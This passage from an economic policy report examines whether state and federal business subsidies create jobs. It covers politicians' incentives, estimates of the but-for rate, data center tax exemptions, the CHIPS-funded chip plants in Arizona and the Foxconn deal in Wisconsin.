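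Voters may also reward governors less for subsidies when they know the trade-offs. According to a review by Good Jobs First, Jensen and Malesky did not find the same reward for governors when they surveyed British voters or when they reworded the question to alert people to what else the money could buy. That seriously limits the survey result, but it fits the idea that governors benefit because voters rarely hear the cost. The review also reports Slattery's response that newspapers seldom mention schools or roads when they cover a subsidy. *Pass the Bucks* similarly defends leaving trade-offs out of the question because a governor's press release doesn't mention them either.

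Slattery's election study was still a working paper when she cited it in 2025, but other research points the same way. Jensen, Malesky and Walsh compared more than 2,000 incentives that American cities gave between 2010 and 2012. They found that elected mayors gave larger incentives and faced looser oversight of the projects than city managers, who are appointed and don't have to win votes.

### Firms, unions and donors

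Firms create much of the competition between states. A large company usually hires consultants, who draw up a short list of sites before any governor hears of the project. The consultants then contact those states and carry offers between them. Both the firm and the governor have a reason to keep quiet about how much the subsidy matters. The firm wants its threat to go elsewhere to remain believable, and the governor wants credit for winning the firm over.

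Building trades unions, which represent electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and other construction workers, have a simpler interest in these projects. Each construction job is temporary, but a series of projects can keep an electrician employed for years. Northern Virginia's electricians enlarged their apprentice classes during one such series. A union can support a data center knowing that it will have only 50 permanent staff, because the union's members work on its construction and then move to the next project.

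The evidence is mixed on whether companies buy subsidies with campaign donations, as critics often suspect. Of the 67 companies that Jensen and Malesky counted in the Kansas City contest, only four gave to the governors' re-election campaigns. The average donation from the subsidized firms was less than $3,000, while the average incentive was more than $4 million. Slattery found no link either. Donations to the governor from individuals and companies in winning counties did not clearly rise after a deal. The Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 allowed companies to spend more on elections, but the affected states did not change their subsidies.

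Accounting researchers Daniel Aobdia, Allison Koester and Reining Petacchi reached the opposite conclusion in a study of nearly 1,000 publicly traded companies that received at least one state incentive between 2000 and 2014, which they describe in ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog. A company was nearly four times as likely to receive an incentive in a state where it gave money to state candidates as in a state where it didn't, and its incentives there were 63 percent larger. Incentives to companies without such connections were followed by more job growth than incentives to companies with them.

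A company might both donate and seek subsidies wherever it does a lot of business, without the donations causing the subsidies. Aobdia and colleagues tried to account for this by measuring how important each state was to each company. They also found that when a governor left office unexpectedly because of a death or an ethics scandal, companies with ties to that governor received fewer and smaller incentives. This is the best evidence that connections themselves matter, since the companies' business in the state presumably hadn't changed.

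These findings may not contradict each other. Slattery studied about 400 very large deals, which attract press coverage and often need the legislature's approval. Aobdia and colleagues used Good Jobs First's database, which also contains many smaller awards that an agency can grant with little attention. Slattery also tested different questions, which were whether a deal brings the governor more donations and whether freer corporate spending leads to more subsidies. Donations could influence routine awards but have little effect on a deal for a car plant that every governor wants.

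Campaign contributions could follow subsidies as well as precede them. Good Jobs First describes a study by Russell Sobel, Gary Wagner and Peter Calcagno of 17 states that sharply increased their subsidies. After the increases, contributions from unions, lawyers and business groups rose by more than $1 million in the average state, and the median incumbent's margin of victory grew by about 7 points.

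Donations may help decide which company gets a subsidy, but they do little to explain why officials present the deal as job creation. A governor repaying a donor would still need a public reason for the subsidy, and jobs would be the easiest one to give.

### Sincere belief in local growth

Many officials probably believe what they say. Before bidding for Hyundai, Alabama's team considered suppliers and rising property values as well as the 2,000 jobs at the plant. That wasn't obviously wrong, since even a job taken from another state is a gain for Alabama. Their constituents weren't skeptical either. In a 2005 poll that *Pass the Bucks* cites, more than 70 percent of Americans thought that tax incentives were a very important factor in where companies locate.

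Officials rarely correct this belief through experience, because when a plant opens after they sign a deal, nobody can observe what the firm would have done without the subsidy. The usual job forecasts don't help, because they are gross counts, which include jobs that would have existed anyway.

States bidding for a plant can also overpay even when officials estimate its value honestly and aren't seeking votes. Suppose five states each estimate what a plant is worth, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The state with the highest estimate will tend to win, and that estimate is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. In Slattery's auction model, even slight over-optimism among the bidders quickly eliminates the gain from competition.

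Some evidence fits sincere concern about jobs. Slattery found that a one-point rise in a state's unemployment rate goes with a 12 percent increase in the chance that the governor gives a large subsidy. But subsidies are also more common when a governor's approval rating is low, and approval falls when unemployment rises. Slattery says she can't tell whether governors in these periods want to create jobs or regain popularity.

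The rest of a governor's budget is harder to explain by concern for jobs alone. Governors who could run again were more likely to give subsidies, but no more likely to increase spending on job training, small business support, schools or colleges. Bartik estimates that all of these produce more benefit per dollar than subsidies do. One explanation is that training programs get less publicity. Another is that a governor can offer a company a tax break within weeks, whereas better schools need money now and take years to improve the workforce. Slattery's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would apply even to officials with no interest in votes.

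### Gift clauses and public purpose

Officials also have a legal reason to talk about jobs. In the nineteenth century, many American states and towns put public money into canal and railroad companies and lost it when the companies failed. Many states then added "gift clauses" to their constitutions, forbidding governments to give or lend public money to private firms. Courts have since interpreted these clauses to allow payments that serve a public purpose, even if a company benefits, so whether a subsidy is legal can depend on what the government says it is for.

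A Colorado case shows how easily jobs can meet this standard. In 1991 the state legislature approved incentives for United Airlines to build an aircraft maintenance center in Colorado. Governor Roy Romer asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the bill was constitutional, as the state's governors may do on important questions. In *In re Interrogatory by Governor Romer*, the court accepted the expected jobs and economic growth as a public purpose and found no unconstitutional gift. United then chose Indianapolis for the center.

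Under this approach, courts mostly let legislators judge whether the benefits are worth the cost. A state's lawyers therefore have good reason to mention employment in an incentive law, but they don't need a large or accurate job estimate. This may explain why the laws mention jobs, but it doesn't explain why officials make jobs the main theme of their press conferences. Gift clauses don't bind Congress, yet federal officials also promoted the 2022 chip subsidies by citing the jobs they would create.

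Arizona's courts require more than a forecast of economic benefits. The city of Peoria, near Phoenix, had agreed to pay up to about $2.6 million in total to Huntington University, a private university from Indiana, for opening a branch campus, and to the building's owner for renovating it. Taxpayers sued. The city argued that the campus would help the local economy, but in *Schires v. Carlat* (2021) the Arizona Supreme Court struck the payments down. The justices compared the payments with the value of what the university and the landlord had promised to give the city. They didn't count expected growth and tax revenue, because nobody had promised to deliver them. They also didn't count opening and running the campus, because that was the university's own business. Under this test, even a careful job forecast can't save a subsidy. The company has to owe the government something of measurable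 value, and the payment can't be grossly out of proportion to it.

Data center tax breaks could fail such a test. The operator's promised investment goes into its own building and servers, much as Huntington's effort went into its own campus. Any jobs it promises are a firmer commitment, but there are few of them. At a 6 percent sales tax, an operator that buys $1 billion of equipment in a year saves $60 million. If it employs 200 people, the state gives up $300,000 per job that year. Construction and supplier jobs, which make up most of a typical forecast, would count only if the operator were bound to provide them.

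The argument has weak points. Most courts are closer to Colorado's approach than to Arizona's. A tax exemption is also harder to challenge than a direct payment, because the state never collects the money. In *Kotterman v. Killian* (1999), Arizona's Supreme Court held that a tax credit was not a use of public money, although that case concerned donations to private schools and other clauses of the constitution. And if a sales tax shouldn't fall on business equipment, as Walczak and Michel argue, then the exemption isn't a gift and needs no public purpose. But a state weakens that defense when it makes each operator sign an agreement with job targets, because it is treating the exemption as payment for something.

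## Would the projects have come without the subsidy?

A subsidy creates a job only if the job would not have come without it. The but-for rate is the share of subsidized projects that would not have come otherwise. If a state subsidizes 100 plants and 20 of them would have gone elsewhere or never opened without the money, the rate is 20 percent, and the state has paid the companies behind the other 80 to do what they already planned.

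The phrase "but for" comes from urban redevelopment, where a city paid to close a gap in a project's financing because nothing would be built without public money. CREC's *Estimating the Influence of Incentives* (2020) describes how people later stretched the idea to cover every kind of business incentive, including those meant to attract companies from other states. Researchers can find a financing gap in a developer's accounts, but they usually have to infer a company's second choice of site.

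### Ways of estimating the rate

The simplest method is to ask the companies. In a survey by Area Development, a trade magazine for corporate site planners, more than 80 percent of responding firms rated tax exemptions and other incentives "important" or "very important" (*To Incent or Not to Incent?*). This doesn't show how many projects would have come without the subsidy. An executive can honestly call a tax break important and still have chosen the site for its highway, and firms that hope for more subsidies have reason to exaggerate.

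Researchers can instead compare subsidized firms with similar firms that received nothing. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, describes a 2019 study by Mary Donegan, William Lester and Nichola Lowe of 2,486 incentive deals in 35 states. Employment grew 3.7 percent more slowly at the subsidized establishments than at the unsubsidized ones, though large firms may account for this result. If incentives often led firms to expand, the subsidized establishments should have grown faster. But firms that seek subsidies may differ to begin with, since a company in trouble has more reason to ask for help.

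Other economists infer the effect of subsidies from the sites that firms chose. Slattery and Zidar describe two such studies with different results. Slattery found that subsidies affect where the largest establishments go, while Evan Mast found that tax exemptions had limited effects on firms moving within New York State. Both could be right, since a carmaker with a nationwide choice of sites and a half-billion-dollar offer is in a very different position from a small firm moving between two towns.

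Researchers also test whether subsidies attract projects by tracking a state before and after it adopts a tax incentive and comparing it with states whose rules stayed the same. This method can mislead because legislatures don't choose at random when to adopt incentives. Virginia passed its first data center exemption in 2008 to attract one particular facility, so the two could have coincided even if the exemption didn't bring the facility there.

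### Bartik's range

*'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) reviews 34 estimates from 30 American studies. It concludes that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive them, so at least three-quarters would have made a similar decision anyway.

The high end of that range has weaker support than the low end. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* summarizes how Bartik sorted the estimates by likely bias. Most came from studies that probably exaggerate the effect, and their median was 23.5 percent. The studies with no obvious bias had a median of 3.4 percent, and those that probably understate the effect pointed to zero. The median of all the estimates was 12.7 percent. Bartik also considers the research as a whole less rigorous than one might hope.

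Whether incentives are worth having depends on where the true rate falls in this range. Bartik calculates that the average package costs more than it brings in at a rate of 3.4 percent and yields a slight net benefit at 12.7 percent. Official evaluations often leave the rate out. Bartik writes in *Reforming economic development incentives* that development agencies sometimes count jobs and tax revenue as if every incentive had decided the company's choice, which amounts to a but-for rate of 100 percent.

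### The cost of each job caused

The but-for rate converts the cost of a promised job into the cost of a job that the subsidy caused:

Cost per job caused = subsidy ÷ (promised jobs × but-for rate)

In Slattery and Zidar's data on large deals with individual firms, the average subsidy was $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $119,000 each.

| But-for rate | Jobs caused | Cost per job caused |
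|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1,500 | $119,000 |
| 25 percent | 375 | $475,000 |
| 12 percent | 180 | $989,000 |
| 2 percent | 30 | $5.9 million |

In any one deal, the subsidy either changes the company's decision, and the state gets all 1,500 jobs for $119,000 each, or it doesn't, and the state gets no jobs that weren't already coming. The lower rows, including the figure of 180 jobs, are averages over many deals and assume that every company keeps its promise. Counting supplier jobs would lower the cost per job, and counting workers hired away from other local employers would raise it.

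The bigger doubt is whether Bartik's range fits deals of this size, because it describes typical incentives, which are small. Virginia's ordinary awards averaged about $205,000 between fiscal 2010 and 2017, according to JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), an earlier report by the state's audit commission. A subsidy hundreds of times larger should change more companies' decisions, and Slattery's result for the largest establishments suggests that it does. If half of these companies came because of the money, the cost would be about $237,000 per job caused, which is still twice the figure calculated from the announcement but far below $5.9 million.

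### State estimates for data centers

State evaluators disagree widely about the but-for rate for data center tax exemptions. The estimates in the table run from 24 to 90 percent.

| Evaluation | But-for rate | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Up to 90 percent | Size of the exemption relative to operating costs |
| Georgia, 2022 | 90 percent | Taken from Virginia |
| Georgia, 2025 | 30 percent | Statistical model |
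| Minnesota, 2025 | 50 percent, falling to 24 percent | Statistical model |
| Virginia, 2026 | 90 percent | Kept from 2019 |

Economists at the University of Virginia, working for JLARC, estimated that Virginia's exemption saved data centers about $400 million between fiscal 2010 and 2017, equal to 21 percent of their operating costs over 20 years. They then applied Bartik's scale, which converts an incentive's size relative to a firm's costs into a but-for rate. For an incentive this large, the rate was up to 90 percent, far above Bartik's range for typical incentives.

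JLARC warned that this method leaves out everything else a company considers when it picks a site. This is a serious omission for Northern Virginia, which had at least two dozen internet exchange points, relatively cheap power, and the federal government as a nearby customer. Data centers that didn't use the exemption, some of which may have been too small to qualify, accounted for 28 percent of the investment announced in the state.

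In 2022, so few companies had used Georgia's new exemption that confidentiality rules kept the state from publishing their data. Hardee, Hill and Shepherd (2022), in the University of Georgia's first evaluation, therefore used Virginia's estimate but dropped its "up to" and assumed 90 percent. They called the Virginia study highly rigorous and thought the figure agreed with what consultants had told them, that a tax break may not "seal the deal" but the lack of one can "kill the deal."

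Three years later the university had information from the state's revenue department on 34 data centers, along with a commercial database of data centers across the country. Justice and Shepherd used these to estimate the 30 percent but-for rate that the auditors later applied to Georgia's job counts. The estimated addition to the state's economy from each dollar of forgone tax fell from about $10.50 in the first evaluation to $2.86 in the new one, mostly because the but-for rate was lower.

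The same researchers explain their model more fully in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Minnesota. The model is a fixed-effects regression, which compares each state with itself over time to control for lasting differences between states, such as climate or a central location. It also adjusts for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They estimated that Minnesota's exemption accounted for 50 percent of data center activity in its early years and 24 percent by the mid-2020s, as other states loosened their own rules to compete.

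Minnesota's figures are better evidence than a cost scale because they are based on actual building patterns, but they have weaknesses. The researchers had no direct count of data center workers in each state, so they estimated employment from floor space. A regression also can't fully correct for legislatures that pass exemptions when they already see an industry coming, which would make the true rate lower than the estimate.

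Evaluators disagree partly because they compare different things. When every neighboring state has the same exemption, it gives a state no advantage, so its estimated effect will be small. A state that repealed its exemption alone could still lose a lot, because it would then be more expensive than all its neighbors. The consultants' remark about killing the deal is about a state in that position, so Georgia's 30 percent may understate what Georgia would lose by acting alone. If every state repealed its exemption together, companies would still need data centers and would presumably still build most of them somewhere in the country.

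The Virginia Department of Taxation still assumes that 90 percent of data centers would not have come to the state without the sales tax exemption. Its *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) mentions that a more recent JLARC analysis went as high as 100 percent, but keeps 90 as the more commonly used rate. Using that rate, the department concludes that the state and its localities could have lost nearly $1.3 billion in net tax revenue on two years of investment without the exemption. The calculation assumes that the other 10 percent of data centers would have come anyway and paid full sales tax.

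That conclusion depends entirely on a but-for rate that the 2019 economists offered as an upper estimate, based on one factor among many. By the department's own revenue figures, the exemption breaks even at a rate of about 75 percent. At Georgia's 30 percent, Virginia and its localities would have collected about $3.9 billion more without the exemption.

### Power, land and fiber

Both sides of this dispute describe site selection in much the same way. A company first shortlists places with enough electricity, suitable land, fiber-optic lines and a low risk of natural disasters, and considers subsidies only in the last phase. WABE, covering the Georgia evaluation, reported that electricity makes up about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating costs and matters far more than tax exemptions.

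A tax break can't make up for missing infrastructure. Oklahoma had an exemption for computer services and data processing firms that nobody used for five fiscal years, and the state's evaluators thought poor broadband coverage had probably kept data centers away. But a tax break may decide between two good sites. All the data center representatives JLARC interviewed said Virginia's exemption had been the deciding factor when development and operating costs were similar. George Mason University (2022) reported that industry experts expected many developers to drop Virginia from consideration without it. These people benefit from the exemption, but their account is plausible.

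North Carolina and Virginia competed this way for an Apple data center in 2009. According to Justice and Shepherd, North Carolina looked like the favorite until Apple signaled more interest in Virginia. North Carolina's legislature then quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million to Apple over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia broadened its own exemption the next year. Because North Carolina had been the favorite before it offered anything, the incentive may not have decided the location. Apple may have used its interest in Virginia to get a subsidy for building in the state it already preferred.

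The answer also depends on the type of data center. In *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Bahar and Wright (2026) compared state incentives with construction spending in counties that host large data centers. Incentives came to about 2 percent of that spending in counties with hyperscale centers, which cloud and AI companies build for their own use, and 62 percent in counties with colocation centers, whose owners rent space to tenants. Bahar and Wright conclude that power, land and fiber determine where hyperscale centers go, and that subsidies probably matter more for colocation centers, which bring the smallest employment gains.

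The hyperscale figure is roughly in line with Virginia's records, which cover both types. Data center operators there reported $48.6 billion of investment in fiscal 2025 and tax savings of $1.9 billion, or 4 percent. Cheaper electricity or a grid connection that arrives a year sooner could easily outweigh a difference of 2 to 4 percent in a project's cost. Microsoft's decision to stop seeking local tax breaks, announced in January 2026, fits this. Local agencies in Georgia had given the company tens of millions of dollars in property tax relief, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). Microsoft probably would not have given up such breaks if they had been deciding where it built, although the announcement doesn't cover state sales-tax exemptions.

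The 62 percent figure needs more caution. A subsidy that is large relative to the investment could change a company's decision, but the ratio doesn't show that it did. There is some supporting evidence from Virginia, where colocation owners and their tenants made up 149 of the 159 users of the exemption by mid-2017. Few other states then exempted colocation centers, so the exemption gave Virginia an advantage.

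If Bahar and Wright are right, most of what a state spends on hyperscale centers probably goes to projects that would have come anyway, and the centers that subsidies can attract add the fewest jobs.

### Jobs in distressed places

The best case for subsidies is that, although most of them are wasted, the rest can be worth a lot in the right place. Bartik makes this argument, though he is critical of most incentives. In a prosperous area with little unemployment, a new plant mostly hires people who already had work or who move in for the job. In an area where many people want work and can't find it, more of the jobs go to residents who would otherwise be unemployed. A job does more good there, so the public should be willing to pay more for it.

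Suppose the average deal of $178 million brings 180 jobs that would not have come otherwise. If a fifth of those jobs raise employment among local residents, the Upjohn Institute's figure for a typical labor market, 36 more residents have work, at a cost of $4.9 million each. If the share in a distressed area were, say, two-fifths, the number would be 72 and the cost about $2.5 million each. A good location can halve the cost, but a low but-for rate raises it by much more.

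Slattery and Zidar found that poorer places also offer larger subsidies and spend more per job, while firms tend to accept deals from counties that are richer, larger and more urban than average. Between 2002 and 2017, West Virginia made four large deals at about $34,000 per job, and California made 13 at about $5,000 per job. For the deals to be equally good value, a job would have to be worth nearly seven times as much in West Virginia as in California.

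Evidence from two states and 17 deals is too limited to settle the question, and a higher price doesn't prove waste, since a less profitable site has to offer more to be chosen. But West Virginia spent $177 per resident on business incentives in 2014 and collected only $118 per resident in corporate tax. Slattery and Zidar point out that the most distressed places may not be able to afford to compete. Their evidence suggests that letting states and counties outbid one another is a bad way to move jobs to poor areas. National funding could avoid that problem, since poor places would no longer pay for the incentives out of their own taxes.

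The argument is weaker still for data centers. Virginia halved its job requirement, from 50 to 25, for data centers in areas of high unemployment. By 2019, only one data center that used the exemption, Microsoft's in Mecklenburg County, had gone to such an area. Georgia set lower thresholds for small counties, with mixed results. One reason, according to Justice and Shepherd, is that residents of struggling areas often lack the skills these employers want, so many of the new jobs go to other people. They add that legislators find it hard to keep a program for poor areas from spreading to other places.

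One industry representative told JLARC, "Data centers are not job creators; they are revenue producers." JLARC proposed further reducing or dropping the job requirement in distressed areas so that they could gain the tax revenue. That may be sensible, since a poor county can use the money for schools and roads. But the argument is based on local tax revenue rather than jobs, and it weakens with every property tax break the county grants to attract the data center.

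## Did subsidized factories and megaprojects deliver the promised jobs?

In most large deals, the company promises jobs at its own site, and officials make a larger forecast that includes suppliers, shops and the rest of the local economy. On average, subsidized plants seem to bring roughly the jobs that companies promise, but researchers have trouble finding the wider gains that officials forecast. Some of the largest deals have done much worse than average.

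### Winning and runner-up counties

Slattery and Zidar's slides, *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), compare counties that won deals from 2002 to 2012 with the runners-up, following each county for five years before and after the deal. Employment in the project's own industry rose by about 1,500 more jobs in the winning counties than in the runners-up, roughly the number that the average deal in their data promised.

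This is the best evidence that companies usually hire about as many people as they promise, but it has limits. It counts jobs across a whole industry in a county, and an industry such as "transportation equipment manufacturing" includes parts suppliers as well as car plants. If a plant promised 1,500 jobs but hired only 1,000 people, and its suppliers hired 500, the total would match the promise. The average could also match the promises even if some plants fell far short, because others hired more than they promised. The comparison shows what a county gains by getting a plant, but not whether the subsidy brought it there.

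Volkswagen's deal in Chattanooga, Tennessee, seems to have delivered the promised jobs. The county gained about 2,750 auto jobs, more than the company had promised. Measured against Huntsville, Alabama, the runner-up for the plant, the gain was about 4,000. Huntsville started with roughly 10,000 auto workers, lost about 3,500, probably to the recession, and recovered to about 9,000. Slattery and Zidar caution that some of Huntsville's losses may be jobs that went to Chattanooga, which the comparison would count twice. Neither figure comes from an audit of the plant, but the plant probably accounts for most of the new jobs.

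The evidence for the forecast gains in the wider economy is weaker. Slattery and Zidar found no strong evidence that the deals increased employment outside the project's industry, total employment in the county, or the share of residents with jobs. House prices in winning counties fell by about 4 percent compared with the runners-up, but this result is only marginally significant, and the decline may have begun before the deals.

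Their method could easily miss a modest gain. The average winning county had about 407,000 residents in 2000, so another 1,000 jobs at shops and suppliers would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in local employment. When they ran the calculation on Chattanooga and Huntsville alone, they found 2,679 more jobs in the industry and 8,782 fewer jobs overall. A car plant did not destroy almost 9,000 jobs, so the overall figure must reflect other differences between the two places.

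A very large gain would be easier to detect. Slattery and Zidar cite an estimate by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, that each job at a car plant creates 14 more in the local economy. At that rate, a plant with 1,500 workers would add 21,000 jobs, perhaps a tenth of the jobs in an average winning county. The evidence is strong against multipliers of that size, but it doesn't show whether a plant adds one local job for each of its own.

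Earlier research found wider benefits. In 2010, Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti compared counties that won very large plants with the runners-up. They found that other factories in the winning counties came to produce substantially more with the same workers, equipment and materials. An older study by Greenstone and Moretti looked at 82 deals, mostly in manufacturing, from the 1980s and early 1990s. It found that employment grew across the plant's broad sector and property values rose by 1.1 to 1.7 percent.

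Slattery and Zidar applied their own method to the plants from the earlier studies and also found wider gains, so the difference in method doesn't explain the disagreement. They think the results differ because the earlier researchers chose projects with large investments, while they chose projects with large subsidies, which states have often given to smaller investments since the 2000s. The economist Carlianne Patrick found that the older result changed somewhat with the choice of runner-up counties. Higher productivity also doesn't necessarily mean more jobs, since a more productive factory can fill its orders with fewer people.

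A very large plant may well help nearby factories, but a large subsidy is a poor sign that a plant will do so.

### Chip plants in Arizona

The largest recent test is in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading maker of advanced chips, is building new factories there, and the American chipmaker Intel is expanding its existing site. Together they have committed about $300 billion through the 2030s. In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper from August 2026, Wu and Liu estimate how these projects have affected local employment.

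To estimate how many people Maricopa would have employed without the plants, they built a comparison county, which economists call a synthetic control, from data on real counties. For each of 11 industries, they took the 40 counties whose employment in that industry was closest to Maricopa's. They left out Maricopa's neighbors, which might share in the boom, and counties with chip investments above $10 billion. They then chose weights for the 40 so that their weighted average employment followed Maricopa's as closely as possible before TSMC broke ground in April 2021.

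The estimated effect is the gap that opened between Maricopa and the synthetic county after that date. For example, if construction employment rose 50 percent in Maricopa and 13 percent in the synthetic county, Maricopa would have about 33 percent more construction workers than expected (1.50 / 1.13 ≈ 1.33). To see how often a gap as large as Maricopa's occurs by chance, Wu and Liu repeated the calculation for each comparison county as if it had won the plants.

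| Industry | Average effect, April 2021 to end of 2025 | Effect in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | No measurable change (2 percent lower) | 7 percent lower, about 1,300 fewer jobs |
| Construction of nonresidential buildings | 33 percent higher, about 4,200 jobs | 47 percent higher, about 6,000 jobs |
| Electrical, plumbing and other equipment contractors | 13 percent higher, about 5,500 jobs | 21 percent higher, about 8,900 jobs |
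| Eight supply chain industries | 5 to 46 percent higher, about 7,100 jobs | About 11,600 jobs |

Construction and the supply chain together gained about 16,800 jobs on average and 26,500 in 2025. But the largest industrial investment in recent American history had not yet raised the number of people making chips in the county.

Wu and Liu give the cost of equipment as a main reason. In 2022 the American chip industry invested about $100,000 per employee, about six times the $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole. These figures cover existing plants, and a new one may differ, but they show how little labor a chip factory needs for its size.

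Intel's cuts are another reason. TSMC employed more than 3,000 people at its Arizona plant by early 2025, while Intel was reducing its workforce in the state. An official can therefore correctly report 3,000 gross new jobs at TSMC while an economist correctly finds no net increase in the county's chip employment. Chip employment also fell in the comparison counties after mid-2024, so the whole industry was probably contracting. Wu and Liu can't tell whether the new subsidized plants contributed to the contraction.

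Wu and Liu found that fewer than a fifth of the supply chain jobs are in factories. The rest are at wholesalers and at engineering and other technical firms. Chipmakers buy highly specialized chemicals and machines, and a supplier won't move its production until local demand is large enough to cover the cost. Until then, it ships from abroad and hires salespeople and technicians in Arizona. Trade figures fit this account, since Arizona's imports of chemicals, machinery and metal products from Taiwan rose after 2021 compared with other states' imports.

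Some of the boom may have reached the rest of the county's economy. Employment rose to about 5 percent above the synthetic county's level in shops and about 3 percent above it in restaurants and hotels, but fell to about 4 percent below it in finance and 6 percent below it in professional services. Consumer and house prices rose 4 to 5 percentage points more than expected. These changes are consistent with a boom that raised both local spending and the cost of doing business. Wu and Liu treat this evidence as only suggestive, because remote work also slowed office employment in places like Phoenix.

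### Maricopa and the average chip county

The national evidence looks different. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) studied every county with a chip facility. It compared 149 counties that had chip facilities to counties that had other high-tech industries, and 83 counties with a chip factory to counties whose chip facilities did no fabrication.

| | Chip counties and other high-tech counties | Counties with and without a chip factory |
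|---|---|---|
| Extra chip jobs per county | 110 | 180 |
| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| Affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| Chip jobs nationally | About 16,000 | About 15,000 |

Employment began rising in mid-2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the law, more than three years before the first major grants became final. Companies seem to have hired in expectation of support. In May 2021, the industry's main trade association had forecast 42,000 new chip jobs. The estimate is a little over a third of that, although many of the plants are unfinished. Erten and colleagues think the gains look modest beside the $52.7 billion Congress provided. They add that an industry that uses so much capital shouldn't be expected to create many jobs, and that the law shouldn't be judged by jobs alone because its main aims were security and a reliable supply of chips.

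The national totals come from multiplying the gain per county by the number of counties. This is risky because the method measures only the difference between two groups of counties. If a chip plant hires an engineer from a county in the comparison group, one group gains a job and the other loses one, so the measured difference is two jobs although the country has gained none. If the law helped both groups equally, the method would miss the gain. Erten and colleagues argue that such spillovers are probably small.

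Maricopa gained about 9,700 construction jobs on average, roughly 50 to 70 times the gain in an average chip county, but no chip jobs. Both studies can be right, because an average over 149 counties hides the few that received most of the money, while Intel's job cuts made Maricopa's chip employment unusually low. Wu and Liu also followed employment to the end of 2025, when the industry had been shrinking for more than a year. Neither study supports the idea that chip subsidies create large numbers of factory jobs.

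### What the Arizona jobs cost

Wu and Liu divide $14.5 billion of federal grants by the 26,500 jobs in 2025 and get about $550,000 per job. Adding $11.2 billion of tax credits brings the figure close to $1 million. Earlier studies of government stimulus spending found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job.

The Arizona figure for grants per job is probably too high. The $14.5 billion combines TSMC's award of $6.6 billion with Intel's whole award of about $7.9 billion, which Erten and colleagues report also covers projects in Oregon and Ohio. Counting only TSMC's award gives about $250,000 per job, so the true cost in grants is between $250,000 and $550,000 per job. The tax credit estimate is also rough, because it applies the 35 percent rate to the companies' first announced budgets, although TSMC's first factory started production while the rate was still 25 percent.

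But the figure leaves out state and local subsidies and uses the 2025 job count, the highest so far, both of which lower it. With the average of 16,800 jobs, the same grants cost about $860,000 per job. More than half of the 2025 jobs are in construction and will end when the factories are built. Wu and Liu expect the cost per job to fall as more factories open, but to stay above the stimulus benchmarks. Even the most favorable calculation, which ignores tax credits, gives $250,000 per job, twice the top of the benchmark range.

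It is also early to judge the results. Only two of six planned factories had begun production by the end of 2025, and the companies had spent less than a quarter of the promised money. Several suppliers have announced plants near Phoenix that are still too small to show up in the data. The supply chain estimates are uncertain because only four of the eight industries pass the test based on pretend winners, and only one passes a stricter test.

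The study's largest assumption is that nothing else unusual happened in Maricopa after April 2021. Wu and Liu checked remote work and population growth and found that neither could explain the main results. But the estimate would include jobs from any other local building boom. Phoenix is a large market for data centers, which employ the same electricians and pipefitters, so some of the construction gain may not come from the chip plants.

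### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2017, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised to invest $10 billion in a display panel factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and create 13,000 jobs. According to FOX6's *Foxconn deal with Wisconsin lowers tax breaks to $80 million*, the state offered $2.85 billion in tax credits, and local support brought the total above $4 billion, or about $308,000 per promised job.

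Foxconn's plan changed within a year or so. In August 2018, Urban Milwaukee (2018) quoted Louis Woo, an assistant to the company's chairman, as saying that six months earlier he would have expected three-quarters of the workers to be on assembly lines. He now expected about 10 percent to be, and the rest to be "knowledge workers," because robots would do nearly all the assembly. Foxconn still promised 13,000 jobs, but the workers who had most reason to welcome a factory, such as unemployed people in Milwaukee and Racine, could no longer expect to get many of them.

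In January 2019, Reuters' *Foxconn reconsidering plans to make LCD panels at Wisconsin plant* reported that Woo thought it more profitable to make the panels in China and Japan. He said of making televisions in the United States, "We can't compete," in remarks that PBS also carried. Foxconn had expected to employ about 5,200 people in Wisconsin by the end of 2020, but a company source now expected about 1,000.

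Most of the Foxconn jobs disappeared because the company decided not to make the product. Robots changed the kind of worker Foxconn said it wanted, but they explain less of the shortfall than it might seem.

| Date | Jobs | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13,000 | Original contract |
| End of 2020 | 579 | Verified by the state |
| April 2021 | 1,454 by the end of 2025 | Second contract |
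| End of 2021 | 768 | State documents |
| End of 2024 | 1,242 | Verified by the state |
| November 2025 | 2,616 by the end of 2029 | Amended contract |

Foxconn earned its first state credits after meeting the hiring and investment targets for 2020. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported that these credits came to nearly $30 million, with only a little over $2 million for jobs and almost $27 million for investment in buildings and equipment. WPR found that Foxconn received another $3.5 million for jobs and $5.1 million for investment the next year. About 85 percent of the credits in those two years were for capital spending, although politicians had promoted the deal as a source of jobs.

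Governor Tony Evers, who took office after the original deal, renegotiated it in 2021. The new contract offered up to $80 million in credits for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment, and it dropped the requirement to make a particular product. The State of Wisconsin announced it in a press release, *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*. A PolitiFact check, BeMiller's (2021) *Gov. Tony Evers doesn’t tell whole story*, rated the savings claim half true. The original credits depended on results, and Foxconn was so far behind its targets that Wisconsin might never have paid anything under the first contract. The original deal's inaccurate forecast was therefore a bigger problem than its cost to the state treasury.

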